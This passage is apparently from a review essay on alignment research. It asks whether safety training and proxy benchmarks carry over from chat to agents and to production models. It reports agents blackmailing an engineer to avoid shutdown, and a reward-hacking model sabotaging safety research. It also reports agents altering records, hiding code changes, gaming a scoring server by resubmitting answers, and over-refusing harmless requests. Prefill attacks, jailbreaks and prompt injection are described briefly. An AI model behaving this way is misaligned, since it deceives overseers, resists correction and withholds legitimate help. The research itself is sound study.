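Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, looked for the step at which refusals disappear. They gave eight open models the same harmful requests under several conditions. Encouraging the model to behave like an agent made little difference. Showing it a relevant tool lowered refusals in all eight, even when they instructed it to answer in words, and telling it to act lowered them further. Llama 3.1 8B refused 94% of requests in conversation and 10% when told to act. Across the eight models,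 the drop ranged from 16 to 84 percentage points.

These comparisons show that refusal is weaker when models act, but not whether training models further to refuse in chat would make their actions safer. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested that directly in *Before Retrieval Begins*. They trained seven open models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 ordinary requests with ordinary answers, with no tool calls. They then gave the models 296 other harmful requests, each with a web page that would help, and recorded whether the model fetched the page.

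The training transferred in three models. The rate of harmful calls fell from 70% to 50% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 85% to 30% in Hermes 3, and from 90% to 28% in Mistral Nemo. These models still fetched pages for at least 95% of harmless requests. The other four models gave no clean result. Two stopped using the tool even for harmless requests, a third used it less often for those requests, and the fourth produced garbled calls. Nawal and colleagues call the experiment a pilot because they ran the training once per model.

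Chat refusal was therefore a poor way to rank models, but training it was useful for some of them. The three models that improved still fetched pages for many harmful requests.

Neither a written refusal nor a refused tool call reliably shows that a model avoided harm. Before the extra training, 34% of the harmful calls came with a written refusal in the same turn, so a person reading only the text would have thought the model had declined. Mistral 7B fetched the page for only 8% of harmful requests, but it often answered from memory, and 67% of its responses overall were harmful.

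### Training agents for safety and then for helpfulness

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studied mistakes that agents make on mostly legitimate requests. In one example, a user asked an agent to raise a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but didn't say by how much. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and overwrote an existing order. After safety training, it asked for the new dose.

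Plaut used DPO on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and scored them from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness on simulated tasks that weren't in the training. The developers had already given all four models safety training, but they did badly on safety before the extra training, which is more evidence that ordinary safety training doesn't cover agents well. After safety training, Plaut trained them again for helpfulness alone and measured how much of the safety gain remained:

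persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) ÷ (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

The average was 0.84, where 0 would mean that helpfulness training had erased the safety gain and 1 that it had done no damage. When the order was reversed, safety training erased almost all of the helpfulness gain. Plaut could not rule out that the helpfulness training was too weak to undo much.

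The same experiment is one of the few that compare training's effects on helpfulness and safety across many training runs. The more helpful the training made an agent, the less safe it became, and changes in helpfulness accounted for 77% of the variation in changes in safety. But helpfulness and safety were almost unrelated (R² = 0.01) across the individual task records from which Plaut built the training data. Researchers who had looked only at those records would have expected helpfulness training to have little effect on safety. The result is an example, from real AI interventions, of the gap that medical statisticians describe between individual-level and trial-level surrogacy.

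The trade-off is avoidable. GPT-5.1 scored well on both measures, and an agent can often do so by looking up the missing information before it acts. Plaut's training didn't produce such strategies even when it rewarded both qualities, though the data for that were limited.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code, without warning the users. The models then misbehaved on topics unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and it did not appear when the code was secure or when users asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. Training on a narrow task can therefore change a model's behaviour broadly,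 and what the task implies about the model's intentions seems to matter.

If bad behaviour can spread in this way, good behaviour might too, which would be encouraging for proxy tasks. But the spread can be hard to see. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixes of insecure code and harmless chat, then asked it the standard questions that reveal emergent misalignment, such as how to make money quickly. Even when 90% of the mix was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 25% when it was also instructed to format its answer as Python code.

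Dubiński and colleagues found a similar result when they trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good chat answers. The models could pass the standard questions and still misbehave when the prompt contained hints of code. The same pattern appeared when they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 9% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

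MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, found a related failure in a more realistic setting. They trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. At about the time it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety research. Safety training on chat prompts then made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks, so a developer who tested only in chat would have missed the remaining problem.

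### Protecting alignment with a few hundred examples

A natural way to try to protect a model's other behaviour during narrow training is to add some examples of good behaviour. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested whether a model can learn something narrow without changing more widely, which they call selective generalisation. They trained Qwen3-8B to give bad medical advice, as a stand-in for a narrow skill that a developer wants. They also trained it on about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, as a proxy for good behaviour in general.

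Mixing these examples into the training did not prevent broad misalignment, because the model learned to do well on the examples without staying aligned elsewhere. Giving the examples enough weight to protect general behaviour made the model worse at the intended task. The best of the seven methods was a penalty that kept the model's predictions on the 300 examples close to those of the original model, but it also had a trade-off.

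A second experiment shows how close the proxy examples had to be to the behaviour they protected. Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Every answer that users proposed in the training data was correct, and the model confirmed it. The model got better at arithmetic but also began to confirm answers it could otherwise identify as wrong, including some about capital cities and medicine. Only examples of correcting users about common divisors protected its behaviour on that task, while examples from more distant subjects, such as capital cities, did not.

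### Rewarding beneficial traits

The broadest success comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues wrote realistic conversations in which it is hard to behave well, such as one where a user wants a definite diagnosis that the evidence can't support. The conversations covered 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. The researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and compared it with a model given the same amount of training on only the usual data.

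The score on the traits rose from 0.41 to 0.61. The new model did better on 44 of 53 other tests of alignment, safety and health, and its average gain across all 53 was 9 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. The average gain was only 3.6 points on the 16 tests built from real users' conversations, which implies about 11.5 points on the 37 artificial tests.

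One version tested transfer more strictly by limiting the examples of beneficial behaviour to conversations about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests from other fields. In programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, its score for not cheating rose from 14% to 40%. But on the test inspired by Betley and colleagues' work, the gain was small enough to be due to chance.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also checked whether the new model did better only because it refused more. Its refusal rate rose from 13% to 24% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. But on prompts that both models answered, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

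The gains were somewhat robust to harmful prompting and training. A prompt that told the models to give poor medical guidance cut the comparison model's average score by 0.25 and the new model's by 0.12. The new model also kept more of its general alignment after later training on bad medical advice. The baseline in that second test had not had any reinforcement learning, so the test can't show whether the beneficial traits or reinforcement learning in general provided the protection.

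Across a range of finished OpenAI models, the average correlation between pairs of alignment tests was only 0.11, which would not have predicted such a broad effect.

### Advice about ethical dilemmas

In its work on blackmail, Anthropic found that the effects of training on chat transferred to agents. In earlier tests, Claude models working as agents had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to Claude 4's safety training, which was almost entirely chat without tools. They tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

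| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Agents behaving well in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with answers that discuss the agent's values | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with values | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice data, a person faces the dilemma and the model only advises them, so the training looks much less like the test. Training on this data still worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about similar scenarios. It also did better on a broader audit of misbehaviour, where training on similar scenarios had not helped.

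Two versions of the model thus had nearly the same score in the scenarios but behaved differently elsewhere. This violates Prentice's fourth condition, because the kind of training still affected behavior among models with similar scores. The scenarios were a useful measure unless the training copied them, which made them misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them.

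Even the better training did not determine how agents would behave in every setting. In a later study on Anthropic's research blog, agents in simulated deployments altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript.

### Three explanations of transfer

One explanation is that training changes a persona. A language model learns to imitate many characters from its training text, and later training selects one to be the assistant. If training makes this character more honest in conversations about health, it may also be more honest when it writes code. This would explain why training a model on insecure code can lead it to praise Nazis. Kutasov and colleagues found further support in one scenario, where the model misbehaved much more when the AI was not called Claude, as though its safety training applied mainly to the Claude character. Training on documents about the company's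 principles for Claude, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* separates persona from refusal more directly. Some researchers need models that comply with every request, for example to test whether a model could help with a cyberattack. Training models only to comply produced some broad misalignment. Also training them on a coherent character that complies for stated reasons reduced the misalignment, and the models still complied. A model can therefore refuse less without becoming malicious, and its refusal rate alone can't show what else the training changed.

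Another explanation is that good behaviour appears where the situation resembles the training. This accounts for the fishing trips, the Python format and the examples about common divisors better than a single persona does, since a model with one bad character should misbehave on the standard questions too. But it doesn't easily explain why the advice data worked better than much more similar scenarios, or why health conversations reduced cheating in code.

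The third possibility is that models learn only a format, such as opening with an apology when a chat request looks dangerous. The difference in models' behaviour between chat and tool use fits this. Rodríguez and colleagues could still tell from a model's internal activity during tool use that it had classified a request as harmful, so the problem arose between classifying the request and refusing it. Some models given simple compliance training also complied with a harmful request and then expressed regret when asked about it, which suggests that the training changed their answers more than their values.

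Gupta and colleagues looked for this missing step inside the models. They found an internal signal associated with refusal that was weaker in four of the five models when tools were present. Restoring it to its strength in chat eliminated only 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four models. In the fifth, it eliminated 90%, almost always because the model stopped calling tools. A weakened refusal signal is therefore at most part of the explanation. Learning a format also can't explain why training on 80 written refusals reduced harmful tool calls in three models.

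The evidence best fits the view that training can shift a model's general tendencies, but that the model also learns which situations they belong to. It may also link them to details that happen to be common in the training data. If so, Dubiński and colleagues' term "conditional personas" is accurate, and varied training should generalize more widely than uniform training because it gives the model fewer such details to rely on.

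### What separates the successes from the failures

The best evidence comes from comparisons within a study, where researchers changed one feature of the training and kept the rest nearly the same.

| Feature added | What stayed the same | Result without it | Result with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for beneficial traits instead of general helpfulness | The conversations | Significant gains on none of 10 tests | Significant gains on 7 of 10 |
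| Discussion of values in the agent's answers | The kind of scenario | 15% misbehaviour | 3% |
| Rewriting advice to fit the company's stated principles | The rest of the method | 19% misbehaviour | About 1% |
| Unused tools and varied instructions | The users' requests | Slower improvement as an agent | Slightly faster improvement |

In the first three comparisons, transfer depended on whether the training rewarded or demonstrated good judgement. Conversations on a relevant subject were not enough, and neither were correct final actions. These results count against film reviews as a proxy, because a model can write a cheerful review without weighing anyone's interests. The fourth comparison supports variety in the training data, as does Azarbal and colleagues' finding that a more diverse set of safety examples protected alignment better than a small general one.

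Another likely reason for failure is that the proxy conflicts with avoiding the harm. An agent can seem more helpful by acting before it has checked anything, and a chat model can seem more agreeable by accepting a stereotype. More training on such a proxy makes the harm worse, however varied the examples are.

Model size and quality may also matter, but their effects can't be separated from other differences between these studies. OpenAI and Anthropic produced the broadest successes, on their own models and with expensive data, and companies have reasons to publish training that worked. Most of the failures involved much smaller open models. Exceptions include GPT-4o, which showed hidden misalignment, and three small models whose refusals carried over to tool use.

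There are also too few interventions to estimate how well any one proxy predicts harm. Jagadeesh and colleagues used 53 tests, but they measured the effects of essentially one kind of training. Estimating a trial-level R² requires many kinds of training, with the same proxy and the same harm measured for each. Plaut comes closest, applying five training sequences to four models at two strengths, but all of them used DPO and a single benchmark. The other experiments differ too much in their proxies, harms and models for their results to be pooled meaningfully.

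## Whether gains on research testbeds reach production models

Researchers usually develop an alignment method on a testbed, which is a small model with a fixed task and a quick way to score the results. They hope the method will also work on production models, the much larger models that companies release. Two Anthropic projects from 2026 partly tested whether methods carry over in this way. AI agents did the research in both projects, so many more methods could be tried than people would have had time for.

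### Weak teachers and strong students

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, studied a small-scale version of this problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model labels examples, some of them incorrectly, and a stronger model learns from the labels. If the strong model only imitates the weak one, it learns the mistakes too. A good training method would get the strong model to use its own knowledge and outperform the weak model.

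The measure of success is performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's score if trained on correct labels − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time after training on correct labels. If training on the teacher's labels brings the student to 75%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points, and the PGR is 0.75.

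The main task was to judge which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer one with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23.

Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weight of some examples. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments, and shared results and code. After five days and 800 combined hours, they reached a PGR of 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) adds that agents without the different starting suggestions soon settled on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human result.

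### Shortcuts

The PGR of 0.97 is probably somewhat too high, because the agents could submit answers to the scoring server as often as they liked and keep the best score. Some trained many copies of a model that differed only by chance, kept the highest-scoring one and used it to train the next generation. They also worked out correct answers by changing their prediction for a single test example and checking whether the PGR rose.

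Other shortcuts avoided the problem of supervision altogether. On a mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On a task of judging whether programs were correct, agents ran the programs against tests. They also grouped programs by which model had probably written them and worked out which groups were more often correct.

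None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries that used them, but the usual safeguard, a withheld test, would not have been enough. Wen and colleagues had set aside harder mathematics and programming questions to test whether methods generalised, and methods that exploited patterns in the data did well on those too, because the same shortcuts worked there.

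### From chat to mathematics, code and Claude

The researchers tried two ideas from the chat task on mathematics and code, adjusting settings but not the methods. The agents' best idea reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human result. The other idea reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied on the student's own judgements before training, and these were much poorer for code.

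They then tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences between helpful answers. The method treats the teacher's label as evidence to weigh against the strong model's own opinion:

1. Ask the untrained strong model which answer is better, using several wordings and both orders.
2. Estimate how reliable the teacher is on examples of each kind.
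3. Combine the two into a corrected label.
4. Train the strong model on the corrected labels, then use its new opinions to correct them again.

Suppose the teacher picks answer A and is right 70% of the time. If the strong model gives A a 10% chance of being better, the combined chance is 21%, and the method favours B. If the strong model gives A a 45% chance, the combined chance is 66%, and the teacher's choice stands. The method therefore corrects the teacher's mistakes only when the strong model clearly favours the other answer.

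On Sonnet 4 the gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues say this happened because the model's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they elicited those preferences poorly, because they made the model choose between A and B immediately, without reasoning first. More generally, they think the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets, and work elsewhere only if those features are also present there.

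This is one attempt with one idea, so it's weak evidence about how often such ideas transfer. It also wasn't the agents' best idea. The technical report gives it a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task, well below 0.97, though Anthropic calls it the most effective method. The idea that had worked on both mathematics and code might have done better.

A method can also fail on a small testbed but work on a large model. Methods that used reinforcement learning, or that taught the student through examples in its prompt, mostly failed on the small models because those models weren't capable enough. Wen and colleagues think these methods might succeed on more capable models.

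### Ten alignment failures

Anthropic's later project was more successful. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten known problems, including deception, jailbreaks, prompt injection and reward hacking. For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours developing ways to train an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each training run took about half an hour on one graphics card.

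The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had covered:

gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of the benchmark results, which multiplies the n results and takes the nth root. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third would have an ordinary average of 54% but a geometric mean of 19%. This gave the agents a strong reason not to neglect any benchmark.

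The best methods closed from 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) to 96% (for reward hacking). For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods chosen for further testing kept their benefit on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

The methods also did better than no extra training in nearly all of the tests with Petri, an auditing tool. In Petri, one AI model invents a situation meant to provoke bad behaviour and talks to the model under test. A judge model then rates the tested model's worst behaviour. The researchers used the withheld benchmark, not Petri, to choose which methods to test further, so that choice is less likely to have inflated the Petri results.

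Cheating was less of a problem than in the earlier project. The agents submitted trained models instead of answers and had no access to the test questions. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases. Most of these attempts involved resubmitting the same model in the hope of a lucky score, and none of the reported methods came from them.

All ten methods lowered scores for following instructions, five of them by about 10 to 12 points. The safety scores don't reflect these drops. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's abilities, but their test was too small to detect drops of this size reliably.

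### One benchmark or several

Chen and colleagues also had agents optimise a single benchmark. For prompt injection, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on the benchmark the agents had worked on. It closed 2% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and widened the gap by 12% on a third.

They repeated this for jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each working on a different benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on the three teams' own benchmarks. But on tests that a team had not worked on, the winning methods changed scores by almost nothing on average. The benchmarks all concerned the same harm, so they were much closer to one another than film reviews are to harm avoidance.

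A single benchmark also rewarded refusing too much. On one jailbreak test, methods that the researchers rejected for over-refusal closed 95% of the gap, compared with 43% for those they accepted. The most extreme rejected model answered only 6% of harmless requests. Scoring models on several safety measures didn't remove this incentive. When agents trained a 32-billion-parameter model against all ten kinds of harm in a joint audit, the highest-scoring version scored more than twice as high as the best accepted one but refused too many harmless requests.

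Even with several benchmarks, a higher score didn't always mean a safer model. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods that ranked differently by benchmark score. Petri's scale runs from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Method's place in the benchmark ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Tenth percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
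| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The benchmarks separated poor methods from decent ones but barely separated decent ones from the best. For deception, a method with a small benchmark gain made the model worse in the audit than no training. With only four methods for each failure, Chen and colleagues can't tell whether the benefit stops in the middle of the ranking or continues too slowly to detect. Similarly, in the steering comparisons, it was easier to identify a weak method using sentiment than to rank strong ones.

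### An early version of Claude Opus 4.8

For a test closer to production, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. The checkpoint, a version saved partway through training, had received some initial training on alignment data but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could change only the training data, and the researchers scored each attempt with a Petri audit that covered all ten failures.

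In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72% after full alignment training.

These two percentages are less comparable than they look. The agent chose its solution because it scored well on this audit, so the 65% partly reflects luck and perhaps fitting to the audit. Anthropic's full training has to cover many problems beyond these ten. Chen and colleagues say the finding doesn't directly apply to overall alignment, and they didn't test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

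### What the two projects tested

The projects seem to disagree about whether testbed gains reach production models, but they mostly tested different things.

| Where the agents searched | Where the researchers tested the result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Chat preferences, 4-billion-parameter model | Mathematics and code, same model | One idea worked on both, the other only on mathematics |
| Chat preferences, 4-billion-parameter model | Chat preferences, Claude Sonnet 4 | Gain within noise |
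| Several benchmarks, models with 2 to 7 billion parameters | Other tests, and models with 4 to 14 billion parameters | Gains mostly held |
| Petri audit, early Opus 4.8 | Same audit, same model | 65% of the gap closed |

Only the Sonnet 4 trial took a method from a small research model to a production model, and that method brought no clear benefit. The Opus 4.8 result shows that an automated search can work when it runs on the production model itself. If such a search takes only 60 hours, developers may not need methods that transfer from small models, at least for failures they can measure.

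Other differences probably helped the later project. Its agents worked on several benchmarks at once, while the earlier agents optimized a single metric. The later agents also started from a survey of published research and mostly refined known techniques. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach based on earlier work. An established technique has often worked on several models already, so it may be less likely to depend on the quirks of a single model.

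The later project's target was also easier, because it was itself a set of proxies. The agents improved some benchmarks, and the researchers then checked other benchmarks and simulated conversations. This resembles confirming a fall in cholesterol with a second laboratory test, without counting heart attacks. In its summary of the project, Anthropic likewise describes audits like Petri as only proxies for real-world misalignment. Some failures may also be too rare or too new to have a benchmark, which would leave the agents nothing to improve.

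### Proxy tasks in interpretability

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, often in the hope of detecting hidden goals or deception. They have a more basic difficulty with testbeds, because it's often unclear what would count as understanding a model better. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had tried to reverse-engineer neural networks as completely as possible, but was disappointed with its progress. As *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains, the team now judges its work by whether it helps with particular tasks.

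Their approach starts with a "North Star", a goal that would help make very capable AI safe, and then looks for a proxy task that tracks progress towards it. In one such task, one group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden goal and another group tries to find it. Their test for a good proxy task is whether success on it would convince researchers that they had moved closer to the North Star. Writing cheerful film reviews would probably fail this test as a proxy for preventing serious harm.

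The team argues that researchers need proxy tasks because the models it worries about most don't exist yet. Researchers can't measure success on those models directly, and without some objective check they can easily persuade themselves that interesting work is useful. The team also warns against optimising a proxy task too hard. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie, could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss real strategic deception.

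Their main example of what goes wrong without such tasks is the sparse autoencoder. A model represents a piece of text internally as a long list of numbers, and each number may contribute to many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is trained to pick a few "features" from a large dictionary and rebuild the list from them. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept.

Researchers judged these autoencoders mainly by how few features they used and how much the model's performance suffered when it ran on the rebuilt list. During 2024 the team found designs that improved these measures. A perfect score would have been excellent, but nobody expected one, and the team could not say how much a smaller error would help or how small the error had to be before the features were useful for anything.

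Google DeepMind learned much more from practical tasks. The team had predicted that a classifier built on a few understandable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. A much simpler steering method did at least as well as they did at suppressing a model's awareness of being tested. Sparse autoencoders were useful for finding things that researchers hadn't thought to look for, such as a hidden goal or an internal signal for whether a model knows about a person.

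The team reported only its own experience. A full test of the quality measures would take many autoencoders and check whether the ones with smaller errors also did better on practical tasks. The team's experience does show that autoencoders could improve on their own measures for months and still perform worse than simpler methods. It also shows that a tool can be poor for one purpose and good for another.

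### Whether alignment research should follow metrics

Marks (2025) makes a more ambitious case for measurement in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*. Researchers who design model architectures or make AI systems faster agree on which numbers should improve. Alignment researchers mostly don't, so they struggle to tell which approaches are working and tend to rely on the opinions of a few senior people.

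Marks proposes a numerical measure of progress in alignment auditing, which means investigating a model for hidden flaws. Researchers would give an AI auditing agent a set of models with known flaws and record how often it finds the flaws, with and without a new tool. A tool that raises the success rate would count as progress. This measure could replace vague aims, such as telling two models apart, with practical ones, such as discovering that a model trained on insecure code has become broadly misaligned.

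Richard Ngo objected strongly in the discussion of Marks's proposal. He argued that major scientific advances introduce new concepts that can't be compared with the old ones on the old scale. Physicists after Galileo, for example, would not have known which number to improve to reach later discoveries. Ngo also thinks that alignment is hard partly because machine learning researchers already focus on improving numbers instead of finding explanations, and that bad metrics are worse than none because they mislead people.

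Marks agrees that a bad metric is worse than no metric, but replies that Ngo has to show what is wrong with this particular one, and that measurement and understanding can support each other. He argues that a good way to show that an insight is real is to solve a problem nobody else can solve, as nuclear physicists did when they built the atomic bomb. Ngo answers that researchers often can't name that problem in advance, and that predicting which puzzles in biology the theory of evolution would solve was about as hard as inventing the theory.

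Much of this disagreement is about when to choose the task. Ngo's argument is strongest against making young researchers spend their careers on a problem someone else picked. It is weaker against using a task to check an existing idea, which the Google DeepMind team recommends for projects that begin from curiosity. But the team suggests exploring for about two weeks before looking for a task, and moving on if there isn't one. Ngo could fairly reply that many important ideas would not survive such a deadline. The team argues that long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps, and that researchers without feedback can spend months on work that leads nowhere.

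Sparse autoencoders provide evidence for both sides. Researchers lost time following one metric, reconstruction error, as Ngo would expect. But the team discovered the problem by using other metrics that were closer to its goals. The single-benchmark experiments also support Ngo's worry, since the agents spent many hours on gains that disappeared on other tests for the same harm. But those experiments don't show that having no metric would have been better, and agents with several metrics did find improvements that carried over.

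*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* also warns that measuring whether a tool changes a model's behaviour will crowd out efforts to understand the model. This is a real risk if funders and employers reward only measured changes in behaviour. A partial remedy is to set tasks that test understanding. For example, researchers can use their explanation of a model to predict which small change to a prompt will stop it from deceiving, and then test the prediction.

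Fabien Roger raised a more technical objection to Marks's proposal. Progress on one test of general ability usually comes with progress on others, but Roger expects a given auditing tool to succeed almost completely on some flawed models and fail almost completely on others. If so, the average success rate depends mostly on which models are in the test set. Roger would put the effort into building models whose flaws existing tools can't find. Marks agrees that building the models is the hard part but gives more weight to gradual improvements in the score.

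### Present-day, constructed and structural proxies

Test models with planted flaws are called model organisms, after the animals that biologists study in place of humans. They are useful because researchers know which flaws were planted and can tell when an auditor misses one. But good ones are hard to make. Marks estimates that the best one available in August 2025 for open-ended audits took 8 to 12 months of full-time work.

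Constructed models may also be too easy a test. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that current models are bad at keeping secrets, so simply questioning them often works. He doesn't expect questioning to work on the systems that worry him most, so a tool that does well on today's test models might be useless on those systems. *The Model Organism Lottery*, by Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues, adds that how easily interpretability methods can find a planted behaviour depends strongly on how researchers trained the model to have it. *On Model Organisms* compares this with cancer research, where laboratory versions poorly match human cancers, which vary from person to person and often occur in old people with weak immune systems.

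Some researchers therefore prefer to study flaws that arose naturally in real models. A method that works on such a flaw has at least worked outside an artificial setting, and the experimenters' choices can't have produced the flaw. The best argument for artificial testbeds is that future models will differ from current ones in predictable ways, which researchers can build into a test model.

One example is the prefill attack, in which a researcher writes the start of a model's answer, such as "My secret is", and lets the model continue. This often works now, so researchers studying current models would recommend it. A more capable model might detect the attack. Researchers can test this by teaching a current model about prefill attacks and seeing whether they still work. Such a model is artificial, but for this purpose it may be a better guide to future systems than an ordinary one. It is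 good for testing a specific prediction but much worse for open-ended exploration, because any surprising result might be a side effect of how the researchers made the model.

Marks wants to use both constructed and production models, because tools developed only on constructed ones might fail on production ones. Researchers could audit models that companies have already released and check whether the auditor finds problems that users later reported, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. This gives researchers a list of real flaws to look for, although it can't include flaws that nobody has noticed.

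Researchers can also look for a structural proxy, an idea proposed in 2026. This is a problem that arises naturally in current models and has the same underlying cause as a feared future problem, even if the two look different. For instance, tiny changes to a picture can make an image classifier mistake one object for another, which shows that the classifier has learned something different from what people see. A future AI system might misunderstand human values for the same reason, by learning a rule that matches what people want only in familiar cases.

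A filter that blocks manipulated pictures would solve the practical problem, but it wouldn't count as success here because it wouldn't show researchers how to make a model learn the right rule. Training a classifier that makes the same judgements as people, even on pictures designed to fool it, would be much better evidence that they know how. Jailbreaks can serve as a similar proxy for language models, where blocking attacks is also different from correcting what the model has learned.

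Researchers who use structural proxies have to assume that the proxy problem and the real one share a cause. Such an assumption can be plausible and still fail. Doctors had plausible causal reasons to suppress irregular heartbeats, but the drugs they used killed patients. More capable models may also develop problems that have no counterpart in current ones. Supporters can reply that a structural proxy is still useful for showing where methods fall short. If researchers can't solve the simpler version of a problem in current models, they have less reason to expect their methods to solve the harder one.

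## Test results compared with behaviour in real use

According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. Checking such a claim requires outcomes from outside the tests, such as what people did with a model's advice, how often it misbehaved with ordinary users, or what it did to real computer systems. A few randomised trials and checked forecasts provide such outcomes, but most of the other evidence comes from single incidents.

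### Trials with patients and laboratory novices

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial, with 1,298 people in the UK, of whether chatbots' medical knowledge helps the public. Participants read descriptions of medical situations, named conditions that might explain them, and decided what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

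The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time when the researchers gave them the situations directly. People using the same models did so at most 34.5% and 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the control group. Users often left out important details, and they didn't always pick out the right condition when the chatbot mentioned it. Simulated patients, played by another language model, did better than the human users, so a cheaper study without people would have missed much of the problem.

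Biology has a similar gap, in measuring how much a model could help someone do harm. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 with scientific training and some programming experience did longer coding tasks. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). Models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

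*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomised 153 novices to use language models or the internet alone for five practical laboratory tasks that together form one workflow. The study ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Only 5.2% of the language-model group completed the workflow, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The language-model group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and a pooled estimate of its chance of success on a typical task was 1.4 times the internet group's (interval 0.74 to 2.62).

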